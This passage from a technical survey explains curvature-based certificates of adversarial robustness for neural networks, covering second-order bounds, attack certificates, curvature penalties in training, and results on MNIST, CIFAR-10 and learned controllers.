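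If the lowest point for the best η lies on the boundary, the lower bound equals half the squared distance to that point. No other boundary point can be closer, so the certificate is exact. This is easy to check after the calculation. To see when it will happen, let r be the distance to the nearest boundary point and g* the gradient of the margin there. The gradient of half the squared distance must cancel η times the gradient of the margin at that point, so η = r/‖g*‖. The certificate is therefore exact when K·r is at most ‖g*‖. For the softplus classifier, K = 1, r = 0.471 and ‖g*‖ = 1.72, so the method gives the true distance of 0.471, compared with 0.442 from the closed formula.

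Singla and Feizi use the same method to solve a companion problem, which is to find the perturbation within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the input that lowers the margin most. The solution is exact if it lies at that full distance from the input. They tested both solutions on MNIST with sigmoid networks of 1,024 units per layer, some trained with a penalty on the curvature limit.

| Layers | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Nearest adversarial input found | Worst perturbation within 0.5 found |
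|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 98.77% | 2.24% | 5.05% |
| 2 | yes | 98.30% | 44.17% | 100% |
| 3 | no | 98.52% | 0.12% | 0% |
| 3 | yes | 97.60% | 22.59% | 100% |
| 4 | no | 98.22% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 4 | yes | 95.24% | 19.53% | 100% |

Singla and Feizi report in their introduction that the method finds the nearest adversarial input in 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of cases, but these figures hold only for networks trained with the penalty. For ordinary networks with more than two layers, exact certificates are almost nonexistent, because the condition K·r ≤ ‖g*‖ is nearly impossible to meet when the proven K is hundreds of times too large.

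By default, the method also considers only one rival class, the one with the second-highest score. The "nearest" adversarial input is therefore the nearest one of that class, and one of a third class could be closer. The last column shows that, for every test image, the method found the worst perturbation of size 0.5 toward the rival class and proved that it was the worst. By contrast, Singla and Feizi note that even verifying robustness within an ℓ2 ball is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

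### Proving that an attack exists

Curvature limits can also prove that an input is *not* robust. If an attacker moves a distance r straight against the gradient of the margin, the slope may flatten out along the way, but no faster than L₂ allows. After the step the margin is at most

m − ‖g‖r + ½L₂r².

Entesari and colleagues call the smallest r that brings this down to zero an attack certificate:

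r = (‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2L₂m))/L₂.

A wrong answer must exist at this distance or just beyond it, even though nobody has run an attack to find one. For the softplus classifier, the formula gives 0.654 and the certified radius is 0.442, so the true distance lies between the two.

The formula has a solution only if ‖g‖² is at least 2L₂m. Otherwise the slope could flatten out before the margin reaches zero. With m = 3 and ‖g‖ = 2, L₂ can be at most 0.67, so the case with L₂ = 8 has a good certified radius but no attack certificate. With L₂ = 0.5, the nearest misclassified input is at a distance between 1.29 and 2.

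Entesari and colleagues tried this on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with a curvature penalty. It classified 56.19% of the 10,000 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 47.16% for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. They obtained attack certificates for 808 images, 645 of them within the budget. These 645 images can't count as robust, so the true robust accuracy is between 47.16% and 49.74%.

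An ordinary PGD attack had already given a tighter upper bound. It reduced accuracy to 48.46%, and the true robust accuracy can't be higher than that because each successful attack finds an input the network misclassifies. Attack certificates do need less computation. Once L₂ is known, each one takes a gradient and a square root, whereas PGD needs many steps per image.

### Is the Hessian worth computing?

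The Hessian bound gives tighter limits than the curvature bound for small budgets, but it requires a matrix of second derivatives and its extreme eigenvalue at every input. Entesari and Fazlyab measured this trade-off on a simulated drone with four rotors. A tanh network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units steers the drone past two spherical obstacles. The task is to enclose every state the drone could reach within one second from a box of starting states.

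The program uses branch and bound: it bounds the output over a box of inputs and, if the bound is too loose, splits the box and bounds the output over each part. Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. The baseline is an earlier method by Sharifi and Fazlyab, which uses the gradient and a local bound on curvature.

| Tolerance | Bound | Branches | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | gradient and curvature limit | 908,000 | 320.4 s |
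| 0.01 | with Hessian | 119,700 | 108.7 s |
| 0.001 | gradient and curvature limit | 1,613,000 | 555.0 s |
| 0.001 | with Hessian | 434,800 | 531.4 s |

At the looser tolerance, using the Hessian cut the number of branches by a factor of 7.6 and the run time by about two thirds. At the tighter tolerance, it cut the branches by a factor of 3.7 but the run time by only 4%. That saving of 24 seconds is smaller than the standard deviation of either method over ten runs, so it may be noise. The run time fell by less than the number of branches because each branch took longer on average with the Hessian, about 2.6 times as long at the looser tolerance and 3.6 times as long at the tighter one.

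Entesari and Fazlyab ran the program on a CPU and expect a GPU version to be substantially faster. The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle, since the Hessian has 36 entries for six inputs but over nine million for a CIFAR-10 image. Iterative methods can estimate the extreme eigenvalue without building the matrix, but, as with the spectral norm, stopping them early gives a value too small for a guarantee.

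### Randomized smoothing gains little from gradients

The most widely used certificate for large networks comes from randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class has probability p, the certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 1 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.84. The formula works for any classifier and doesn't require L₁ or L₂ of the network itself, because averaging over the noise gives Φ⁻¹(p) a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

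Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, asked whether using the gradient of p could increase this radius, as it does for ordinary smooth networks. They proved that averaging over noise limits curvature as well as slope, and derived a certified radius from p and the size of its gradient. They showed that this is the largest radius these two values can certify by constructing, for each possible pair, a classifier whose prediction changes at exactly that distance.

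The gain is greatest when the gradient is zero. For σ = 1, their formula raises the radius from 0.84 to 1.27 at p = 0.8, and from 2.33 to 2.58 at p = 0.99, roughly what would happen if half of the wrong answers disappeared. Without gradient information, the worst case is a flat boundary with all the wrong answers on one side, which produces the largest possible gradient. A gradient of zero rules out that arrangement, but the wrong answers can still lie in two regions on opposite sides of the input, so that their effects on the gradient cancel and an attacker only has to move toward one of them.

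Most inputs have a nonzero gradient and gain less. Using the gradient also requires estimating it from noisy copies of the input, and in Levine and colleagues' method the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of input values. (Mohapatra and colleagues, who found the same certificate independently, reduced this to the square root of the number of input values.) On MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, significant gains appeared only with 10 million noisy copies per image. With fewer copies, the certificates could get worse, because splitting the permitted chance of error between two estimates makes each less precise.

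A variant called dipole smoothing avoids the dependence on dimension by testing noise in opposite pairs, x + z and x − z. If the network misclassifies both points in a pair, they can't both lie in the direction of a single attack. The method modestly improved results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mainly for images whose radii were already small.

Using the gradient helps less for smoothed classifiers than for ordinary networks, probably because a smoothed classifier's Lipschitz constant, L₁, is already the best possible one. An ordinary network's provable constant is often many times the slope near the input, so the gradient can tighten the bound considerably.

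### Can a better Lipschitz estimate do the same job?

This suggests a rival approach that leaves curvature out and improves L₁. The radius of 0.3 in the worked example is small because the constant of 10 covers the whole input space. The network may be much less steep over a small ball around x. Xu and Sivaranjani calculate a limit L on the slope within a ball of radius ε and certify the smaller of m/(√2·L) and ε, since L applies only inside the ball. They repeat this for several values of ε.

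For the softplus classifier, the global Lipschitz constant gives a radius of 0.181, the exact local Lipschitz constant gives 0.426, and the curvature bound gives 0.442. Local information about slope alone is therefore enough to get almost all of the curvature bound's improvement over the global constant.

A local slope limit derived from L₂ never certifies a larger radius than the curvature bound. With m = 3, ‖g‖ = 2 and L₂ = 8, the slope within distance ε is at most 2 + 8ε, which certifies a radius of 0.50, compared with 0.65 from the curvature bound. The radius is smaller because the calculation uses the maximum slope for the whole path, although the slope can reach that maximum only at the end. To match 0.65, a separate method would have to prove that the slope stays below about 4.6 throughout a ball of that radius. This is possible if the slope grows less than L₂ allows, and a good local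 estimate can then certify a larger radius than the curvature bound.

Local estimates have improved. On a randomly generated 40-layer network, Xu and Sivaranjani's most accurate variant gave a limit over ten million times tighter than that of a leading global method. The running time of their algorithms grows only linearly with depth, and the algorithms also work for ReLU networks, which have no finite L₂. Changing the network can tighten the estimates further. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* cites earlier work that put a trainable ceiling on the output of each ReLU, which tightened the local constant and improved certified robustness.

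Another option is to design the network so that its global constant is tight, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. Networks with a constant of 1 still need training for large margins because, as Brau and colleagues point out, their certified radii are otherwise close to zero. If such a network's gradients are close to 1 at most inputs, the tie formula implies that a curvature bound can help very little.

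Singla and Feizi give the clearest direct comparison between slope and curvature methods. They compared their curvature method with CROWN, a slope-based method that bounds each unit's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. The table shows the mean certified ℓ2 radius for sigmoid networks on MNIST.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
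| 2 | standard | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 3 | standard | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 4 | standard | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 2 | light curvature penalty | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 3 | light curvature penalty | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 4 | light curvature penalty | 0.41 | 1.05 |

For networks with three or four layers and standard training, the slope method gives much larger certificates, because the provable limit on curvature grows quickly with depth. A light penalty during training reverses the result. The choice of method therefore depends largely on whether the designer controls the training. A local Lipschitz estimate is better for an existing deep network and for any ReLU network. For a smooth network trained to have a small provable L₂, the curvature certificate was more than twice as large as the slope certificate in these tests.

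The 2025 estimates are newer than CROWN and might narrow that lead, but Xu and Sivaranjani compared their bounds only with other Lipschitz estimates, so this remains untested in their work. Curvature can also be bounded only near the input, which raised Singla and Feizi's mean radius for two-layer sigmoid networks from 0.50 to 0.58. The gain almost vanished for networks already trained for low curvature, and a straightforward extension to deeper networks brought no significant improvement.

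## How is the curvature of a whole network bounded, and what can be certified?

The certificates in the previous section need a proven upper bound on L₂. This bound has to be calculated from the weights, because sampling can't rule out higher curvature at points that weren't sampled. The calculation takes a few lines for a network with one hidden layer. It is still easy for deeper networks, but the resulting bound can be thousands of times too large.

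### One hidden layer

Suppose hidden unit i computes σ(zᵢ), where zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ and σ is a smooth activation function such as softplus. Apart from a constant, the margin is a weighted sum of these units, m(x) = Σ vᵢσ(zᵢ), where vᵢ is the unit's output weight for the correct class minus its output weight for the rival. Differentiating once gives the gradient, Σ vᵢσ′(zᵢ)wᵢ. Differentiating again gives the Hessian:

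H = Σ vᵢσ″(zᵢ)wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Each unit bends the margin in one direction only, along its own weight vector, and doubling that vector quadruples the bend.

The input affects H only through the values σ″(zᵢ), which have known bounds. Singla and Feizi use these bounds to build two fixed matrices, P and N. P sets each σ″(zᵢ) to the bound that makes the term vᵢσ″(zᵢ) as large as possible, and N sets it to the bound that makes the term as small as possible. At every input, the eigenvalues of H lie between the smallest eigenvalue of N and the largest eigenvalue of P.

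For example, a network with two softplus units, first-layer weights diag(3, 1) and output weights (2, −1) computes m(x) = 2s(3x₁) − s(x₂), where s is softplus. The second derivative s″ lies between 0 and 1/4. The curvature along x₁ is 2 × 9 × s″(3x₁), which lies between 0 and 4.5, and the curvature along x₂ is −s″(x₂), which lies between −0.25 and 0. The Hessian is diagonal, so all its eigenvalues lie between −0.25 and 4.5.

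Keeping the limits on upward and downward curvature separate can give a larger certified radius, because only downward curvature can help an attacker reduce the margin. At the input (0.5, 0), the margin is 2.71 and the nearest point where it reaches zero is 0.764 away. The closed radius formula from the previous section certifies a radius of 0.542 with the downward limit of 0.25, but only 0.455 with a limit of 4.5, barely more than the 0.445 from the global Lipschitz constant. Singla and Feizi's convex search finds the exact distance with the limit of 0.25, but not with 4.5.

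The bound is exact in this example because the two units respond to different features. In a larger network, the bound assumes that every unit can reach its worst-case σ″ at the same input. For softplus, σ″ peaks at zᵢ = 0, so the input would have to lie on the hyperplane zᵢ = 0 of every contributing unit, which is usually impossible with a thousand units.

The choice of activation function matters for both the slope and the bend. Singla and Feizi derive these limits:

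| Activation | Largest slope | Range of second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| Tanh | 1 | −0.77 to 0.77 |

### A formula for deeper networks

In a deeper network, every hidden layer adds a bend of its own. Singla and Feizi use the chain rule to write the Hessian of one output as a sum over the hidden layers:

H = Σ Bᵀ·diag(F ⊙ σ″(z))·B.

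Here z holds the inputs to the activation functions of one layer, B is the Jacobian of z with respect to the network's input, F is the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's activations, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With one hidden layer, B is the first weight matrix, F is the list of output weights, and the formula reduces to the one above. B appears twice because a perturbation δ changes z by Bδ to first order, and the resulting curvature term is quadratic in Bδ. The later layers act on that term linearly, so F appears only once.

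This expression is exact at any given input. To get a limit K that holds at all inputs, Singla and Feizi replace each factor with an upper bound. The size of B is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer, multiplied by the activation's largest slope once for each activation passed on the way. For F, they replace every entry of the later weight matrices with its absolute value, multiply the matrices together, again with a slope factor for each activation, and take the largest entry of the result. For the network in the example, this gives K = 0.25 × 3² × 2 = 4.5.

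K bounds the absolute value of the curvature, so the eigenvalues lie between −K and K. For networks with two or more hidden layers, Singla and Feizi give only this symmetric bound. In the example, it would replace the useful lower bound of −0.25 with −4.5.

Two of the replacements make the bound much looser. One multiplies the layers' spectral norms, as if each layer stretched most in exactly the direction the previous layer had stretched, and K contains the square of that product. The other makes the weights positive, which removes all cancellation between paths through the network. Two paths that contribute +5 and −5 to F add up to 0, but they count as 10 in the bound.

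### The composition rule

Entesari and colleagues bound the network's curvature without writing down a Hessian. They work out how the curvature constant changes when one function feeds into another, then apply the result layer by layer.

Let h(x) = f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the Jacobian of h is the Jacobian of f at g(x) times the Jacobian of g at x. Now compare two inputs a distance d apart. The Jacobian of g differs between them by at most L₂(g)·d, and multiplying by the Jacobian of f can enlarge that difference by a factor of L₁(f). The Jacobian of f differs as well, because its own input has moved by up to L₁(g)·d. That difference is at most L₂(f)·L₁(g)·d, and multiplying by the Jacobian of g can enlarge it by another factor of L₁(g). Adding the two effects and dividing by d gives

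L₂(h) ≤ L₁(f)·L₂(g) + L₂(f)·L₁(g)².

In a network, g is all the layers so far and f is the next one. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of 1, the limit after two layers is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2² = 6. After three it is 2 × 6 + 1 × 4² = 28, and after four it is 2 × 28 + 1 × 8² = 120. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead, each new layer adds 1 to the limit.

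| Layers | Lipschitz bound, 2 per layer | Curvature bound, 2 per layer | Curvature bound, 1 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 10 |

In the middle columns, the curvature bound grows roughly as the square of the Lipschitz bound. Rescaling the scores removes only part of this growth. Dividing the ten-layer network's scores by 1,024 would reduce its Lipschitz bound to 1 without changing any of its answers, but its curvature bound would still be about 512, compared with 10 for the network built from layers with constant 1.

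The rule needs a curvature constant for each layer. For a layer σ(Wx), Entesari and colleagues multiply each row of W by its Euclidean length, take the spectral norm of the resulting matrix, and multiply that by the largest value of |σ″|. With softplus and weights diag(3, 1), this gives 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The output layer, with weights (2, −1), is linear, so it has no curvature, and its Lipschitz constant is √5. The rule gives √5 × 2.25 = 5.03 for the whole network, slightly looser than the bound of 4.5 from Singla and Feizi's formula.

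The rule makes up for this in deep networks because it can use any valid Lipschitz bound for the part of the network below a layer, not just the product of spectral norms. Entesari and colleagues use LipLT, a method that splits each activation into a linear function and a remainder. Softplus has slopes between 0 and 1, so it equals t/2 plus a function with slopes between −½ and ½. The linear parts of consecutive layers combine into matrix products, and the method computes the norm of each product instead of multiplying the norms of the separate matrices. In the example, this lowers the Lipschitz bound from 6.71 to 6.40, while the true constant is 6.08. A similar small reduction occurs at every layer and carries into the curvature bound, where the Lipschitz bound is squared.

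To test the bound on its own, Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer MNIST network with a curvature penalty and certified it twice with Singla and Feizi's convex search, changing only the curvature bound. The composition rule gave larger certified radii. It also covers networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and applies directly to convolutional layers. Singla and Feizi note that their formula extends to convolutions, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication, but Entesari and colleagues say the size of the matrices would make the computation impractical.

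The composition rule requires a gradient that changes at a limited rate, but not a second derivative at every point. It therefore applies to the exponential linear unit, a common activation that equals t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 for negative t. The slope of this function is continuous, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero, so a formula that uses σ″ is undefined there.

### Anchored constants

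The composition rule also has a version for the anchored constants of the previous section, which fix one of the two compared points at x:

L₂(h at x) ≤ L₁(f)·L₂(g at x) + ‖Dg(x)‖·L₂(f at g(x))·L₁(g at x).

The size of g's Jacobian at x, which the program can compute, replaces one of the two factors of L₁(g). Anchored constants replace the other factor and both curvature constants. Only L₁(f) stays global, because the derivation evaluates the Jacobian of f at the perturbed point, which could be anywhere.

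Suppose again that two layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of 1, which gives a global limit of 6. Suppose also that the first layer has a Jacobian of size 0.5 at x and an anchored Lipschitz constant of 1.5, and that both layers have an anchored curvature constant of 0.8. The anchored limit is then 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2.

The gain from anchoring depends on each unit's pre-activation t at the input x. For the slope of softplus, the global Lipschitz constant is 0.25. The anchored constant is 0.236 at t = −1, near where softplus bends most, and 0.145 at t = −4. In the softplus classifier of the earlier sections, the relevant unit has t = −1, so anchoring raises the certified radius only from 0.442 to 0.445. The gain also depends on the activation function. Anchoring can lower the Lipschitz constant of tanh itself, which levels off on both sides, but not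 that of softplus, because a straight line from any point on the softplus curve to one far enough to the right has a slope close to 1.

### Turning the bound into a penalty

Both limits are differentiable functions of the weights, so training can reduce them directly. Singla and Feizi add γK to the usual loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. K depends on the weights and the pair of classes but not on the image, unlike curvature estimated at the training images. Penalizing that estimate can improve robustness in practice but provides no guarantee of it.

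The only unusual step is differentiating the spectral norm. If v is the unit vector that a weight matrix W stretches the most, and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv, the derivative of the spectral norm with respect to W is uvᵀ. Power iteration finds u and v by repeatedly applying W and its transpose. The weights barely change in one training step, so each step can start from the previous vectors and run a single iteration.

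The next table shows the effect on sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer, trained on attacked MNIST digits. "Measured" is the largest curvature that Singla and Feizi found at any test image, averaged over pairs of classes. "Proven" is the average limit K. The true maximum lies between them.

| Layers | Penalty γ | Measured | Proven | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 2 |
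| 3 | 0 | 19 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 6 |

In the four-layer network, the penalty lowered the measured curvature by a factor of about 50 and the proven upper bound by a factor of more than 30,000. The network became flatter, but most of the improvement in the bound came from weights for which the formula overestimates curvature by less.

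The robustness figures show the same pattern. A three-layer sigmoid network that Singla and Feizi trained on PGD attacks kept 96.14% accuracy under a PGD attack of ℓ2 radius 0.5, but its certified accuracy at that radius was zero. A network trained with the curvature penalty kept 95.70% under the same attack and had a certified accuracy of 94.99%. The penalty therefore left robustness to PGD about the same but allowed nearly all of it to be certified.

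### Certified accuracy on MNIST

That second network was trained with Singla and Feizi's Curvature-based Robust Training, which combines the penalty with adversarial training. The method finds its perturbations with the convex search described in the previous section instead of PGD. Much of the gain comes from the penalty alone. At a radius of 0.5, ordinary sigmoid networks with two, three and four layers had certified accuracies of 54.17%, 0% and 0%. Without any adversarial training, a penalty of γ = 0.01 raised these to 83.53%, 88.33% and 89.61% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

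For their main comparison, Singla and Feizi used a larger radius, 1.58, and softplus networks. They compared their method with two others that also train for a certificate. CROWN-IBP uses interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper bounds for every unit through the network. COAP constructs a convex shape that contains every output an attacker could produce. The table gives the better of these two methods' results at each depth.

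| Layers | Curvature: accuracy | Curvature: certified | Best rival: accuracy | Best rival: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% (CROWN-IBP) | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% (CROWN-IBP) | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% (COAP) | 44.66% |

Singla and Feizi describe all three rival figures as results of interval bound propagation, although the last belongs to COAP.

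Part of this large lead may come from the test's set-up. Intervals describe a box, which suits an ℓ∞ budget better than the ℓ2 ball used here. The curvature certificates also consider only the runner-up class, while interval-based methods normally check every class. This probably makes little difference on most images. In a related test on a two-layer sigmoid network, the mean certified radius was smallest against the runner-up, at 1.55, compared with 2.00 against a randomly chosen class and 2.41 against the least likely one.

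The curvature method's lead also shrinks at smaller radii and in deeper networks. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 93–96% of test images, compared with 90–91% for the best competing method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, its lead at radius 1.58 fell from 5.8 percentage points with two layers to 1.5 with four.

Deeper networks needed a stronger penalty to reach this level of certified accuracy. With a penalty weight of γ = 0.01, the four-layer softplus network had a certified accuracy of 6.25% at radius 1.58. Raising γ to 0.07 increased certified accuracy to 53.19% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 97.80% to 95.60%.

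Singla and Feizi also ran randomized smoothing, the noise-based certificate from the previous section, at radius 0.5. On sigmoid networks, their method scored higher with two layers (95.61% against 93.75%) and three (94.99% against 94.00%), and slightly lower with four (93.41% against 93.68%). They caution that the two are not directly comparable, because a smoothing certificate, unlike a curvature certificate, has a small chance of being wrong.

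### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Singla and Feizi report only a few results on colour photographs, in an appendix, because small fully connected networks do poorly on such images. With the penalty, their four-layer network classified 48.28% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 21.07% at radius 0.5. Without the penalty, the certified accuracy was zero.

In 2024, Entesari and colleagues used three architectures: a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, one with six fully connected layers, and a residual network whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1. For the residual network, the composition rule reduces to adding the layers' curvature constants. Their baselines were CRM, their laboratory's earlier method of training for large margins using Lipschitz bounds, and SLL, the method that keeps the residual layers' Lipschitz constants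 at 1.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional | curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected | standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
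| Fully connected | curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Constant 1 | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Constant 1 | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty did better than CRM in every column. Compared with standard training, the fully connected network lost no accuracy, while the convolutional one lost almost 19 percentage points and ended up slightly behind the fully connected one. The training schedule may explain part of this. Entesari and colleagues adjusted the strength of the penalty during training, aiming for a training accuracy of at least 60%, so a network able to reach 80% had much more accuracy to lose.

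The penalty was less clearly successful when added to a network that already had a Lipschitz constant of 1. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 57.2% to 53.2%, while certified accuracy rose by 1.6 points at the smallest perturbation budget and by 5.1 points at the largest. The trade is therefore poor for very small perturbations and better for larger ones.

Low curvature may make a network more robust, and it may also bring the certified radius closer to the network's actual robustness. The table doesn't separate these two effects. Entesari and colleagues did compare certificates on one fully connected network trained with the penalty, and the curvature radius was larger than the Lipschitz radius at every test image.

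All of these figures are now outdated. The largest network in the table has 4 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the LipNeXt models mentioned earlier.

### Where the bounds stop working

Depth is the main obstacle to certifying a network trained in the ordinary way. For one such network with only four layers, the proven upper bound on curvature is 343,582, while the largest measured curvature is 87, which makes the certificate useless. Entesari and colleagues name tighter bounds for deeper networks as future work.

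The methods also require smooth activations, which rules out ReLU. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead enclose each ReLU between two parabolas within a ball around the input. This gives a quadratic lower bound on the margin, whose nearest zero they can find exactly. On an ordinary MNIST network, the mean certified radius was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the ReLU version of the slope-based CROWN method, but the computation took 2.3 seconds per image instead of 0.14.

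Normalization layers cause a different problem. Batch normalization divides each feature by its size across the current batch of inputs. Such layers cause the exponential growth proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, even when every weight matrix is orthogonal and so stretches nothing. The theorem covers Lipschitz constants, not curvature, but the composition rule contains the squares of those constants, so a curvature bound for such a network would grow at least as fast. Keeping each weight matrix at norm 1 is then not enough to get the slow growth in the last column of the table of layers above. The problem is milder for a finished classifier, which normally divides by stored averages, so each normalization layer is a fixed rescaling that the bound can include.

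### Verifying learned controllers

Curvature bounds fit more naturally in control engineering, where networks are small and have few inputs. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network to steer a machine and another to represent a Lyapunov function, which is used to prove that the steering works. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that is positive away from the target state and decreases as the machine moves. If it decreases from every state outside a small region around the target, despite any disturbance within a stated limit, the machine must end up near the target and stay there.

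Wei and colleagues build the Lyapunov function from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. In principle this loses no generality, because a Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by a positive number. They prove that the Hessian of such a network is at most the number of hidden layers times the largest absolute value of the activation function's second derivative. For tanh and three hidden layers, the bound is 3 × 0.77, or about 2.3. They compared this bound with the one Singla and Feizi's formula gives for ordinary networks with random weights, and between two and five layers the bound for the ordinary networks grew much faster.

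Their program verifies the conditions using branch and bound, as in the drone example of the previous section. It bounds the function on each box of states using the function's value and derivatives at the centre of the box. A loose curvature constant does little harm here, because halving the width of a box divides the curvature term by four.

Wei and colleagues also give worst-case limits on the number of boxes. For four state variables, a unit cube, a tolerance of 0.001 and constants equal to 1, the limit is about 1.6 × 10¹³ boxes with a Lipschitz bound alone and 1.6 × 10⁷ with a curvature bound. Both limits grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the approach could not handle the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

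One test system, a cart that balances a pole, has four state variables. With a two-layer Lyapunov network, checking that the function decreases took 89 seconds on a CPU and 13 on a GPU. dReal, a general-purpose solver that runs on a CPU and uses no derivative bounds, had not finished after four hours. With four layers, the check took 78 seconds on the GPU. For a robot arm with eight state variables and a two-layer network, it took nine and a half hours on the GPU.

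## How can training penalise gradient variation?

Singla and Feizi's penalty, described in the previous section, limits curvature at every input, but it needs smooth activations and its bound on curvature becomes very loose in deep networks. Other penalties estimate curvature only around the training images. They give no guarantee, but they can be used on large image classifiers because they never form the input Hessian.

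For one CIFAR-10 image, that matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. In 32-bit numbers it takes up 38 megabytes, or 4.8 gigabytes for a batch of 128 images. Computing it would also take at least one backward pass (the computation that returns a gradient) for each of the 3,072 columns. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the matrix has 22.7 billion entries.

### Curvature from Hessian-vector products

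Training can work with the product Hz for a few chosen directions z. This product is a vector with one entry per input value, and it gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along z. The simplest way to estimate it is the finite difference described in the first section:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h.

This estimate takes two gradients, and its value depends on h even for a smooth function. For the margin of the softplus classifier at (2, −1), the exact rate of change of the slope along x₂ is −0.79, but a step of 0.1 along x₂ gives −0.80 and a step of 1 gives −0.92. Very small steps cause a different error, because dividing by h magnifies the rounding errors in the two gradients.

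An exact method computes Hz without a step length. If z is fixed, gᵀz is a single number whose gradient with respect to the input is Hz, so one more backward pass, through the gradient calculation, gives the product. Pearlmutter published this method in 1994, and *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) uses it for its penalty. Because the program stores only vectors, the same approach works for far larger matrices. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) applies it to the weight Hessian of language models.

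Random probes can be used with these products to estimate total curvature. If the entries of z are independent standard normal variables, the average of ‖Hz‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which is the square of its Frobenius norm. This holds because z has an average squared component of 1 along every eigenvector, and H multiplies each component by its eigenvalue. The error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of probes, as *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) notes. It can be large when a few eigenvalues dominate. For eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, with the rest zero, the true value is 126, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 146 with one probe and 15 with 100.

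Power iteration, which Singla and Feizi use on weight matrices, can find the largest eigenvalue of H instead. Each round multiplies a vector by H and rescales the result to length 1. In the same example, each round doubles the component along the first eigenvector relative to the second. If the two components start equal, the estimate is 9.996 after five rounds. Convergence is much slower when the top eigenvalues are close together.

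The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest *absolute* value, which may be negative. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian H range from −12 to 10, it returns −12, which corresponds to a direction where the loss curves downward. Iterating with H + 12I instead adds 12 to every eigenvalue, so the method returns 22, and subtracting 12 gives ν = 10.

### CURE

CURE, a curvature regularization method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, starts from the random-probe formula because penalising the sum of squared eigenvalues pushes them all toward zero. But each probe takes a backward pass, and only a few eigenvalues are large. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.02 along the most curved direction, so it captures very little of the curvature there. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) identifies the same problem for a related matrix and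 proves that the chance of a random vector lining up with the top eigenvector falls exponentially with the dimension.

The gradient is a much better choice. On CIFAR-10, its average component along the most curved direction was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. CURE therefore replaces the random probes with a single direction for each image. One update works as follows:

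1. Compute the input gradient ∇ℓ(x).
2. Take the sign of each entry and scale the resulting vector to length 1. This is z.
3. Compute the gradient again at x + hz.
4. Add γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² to the ordinary loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty, and update the weights.

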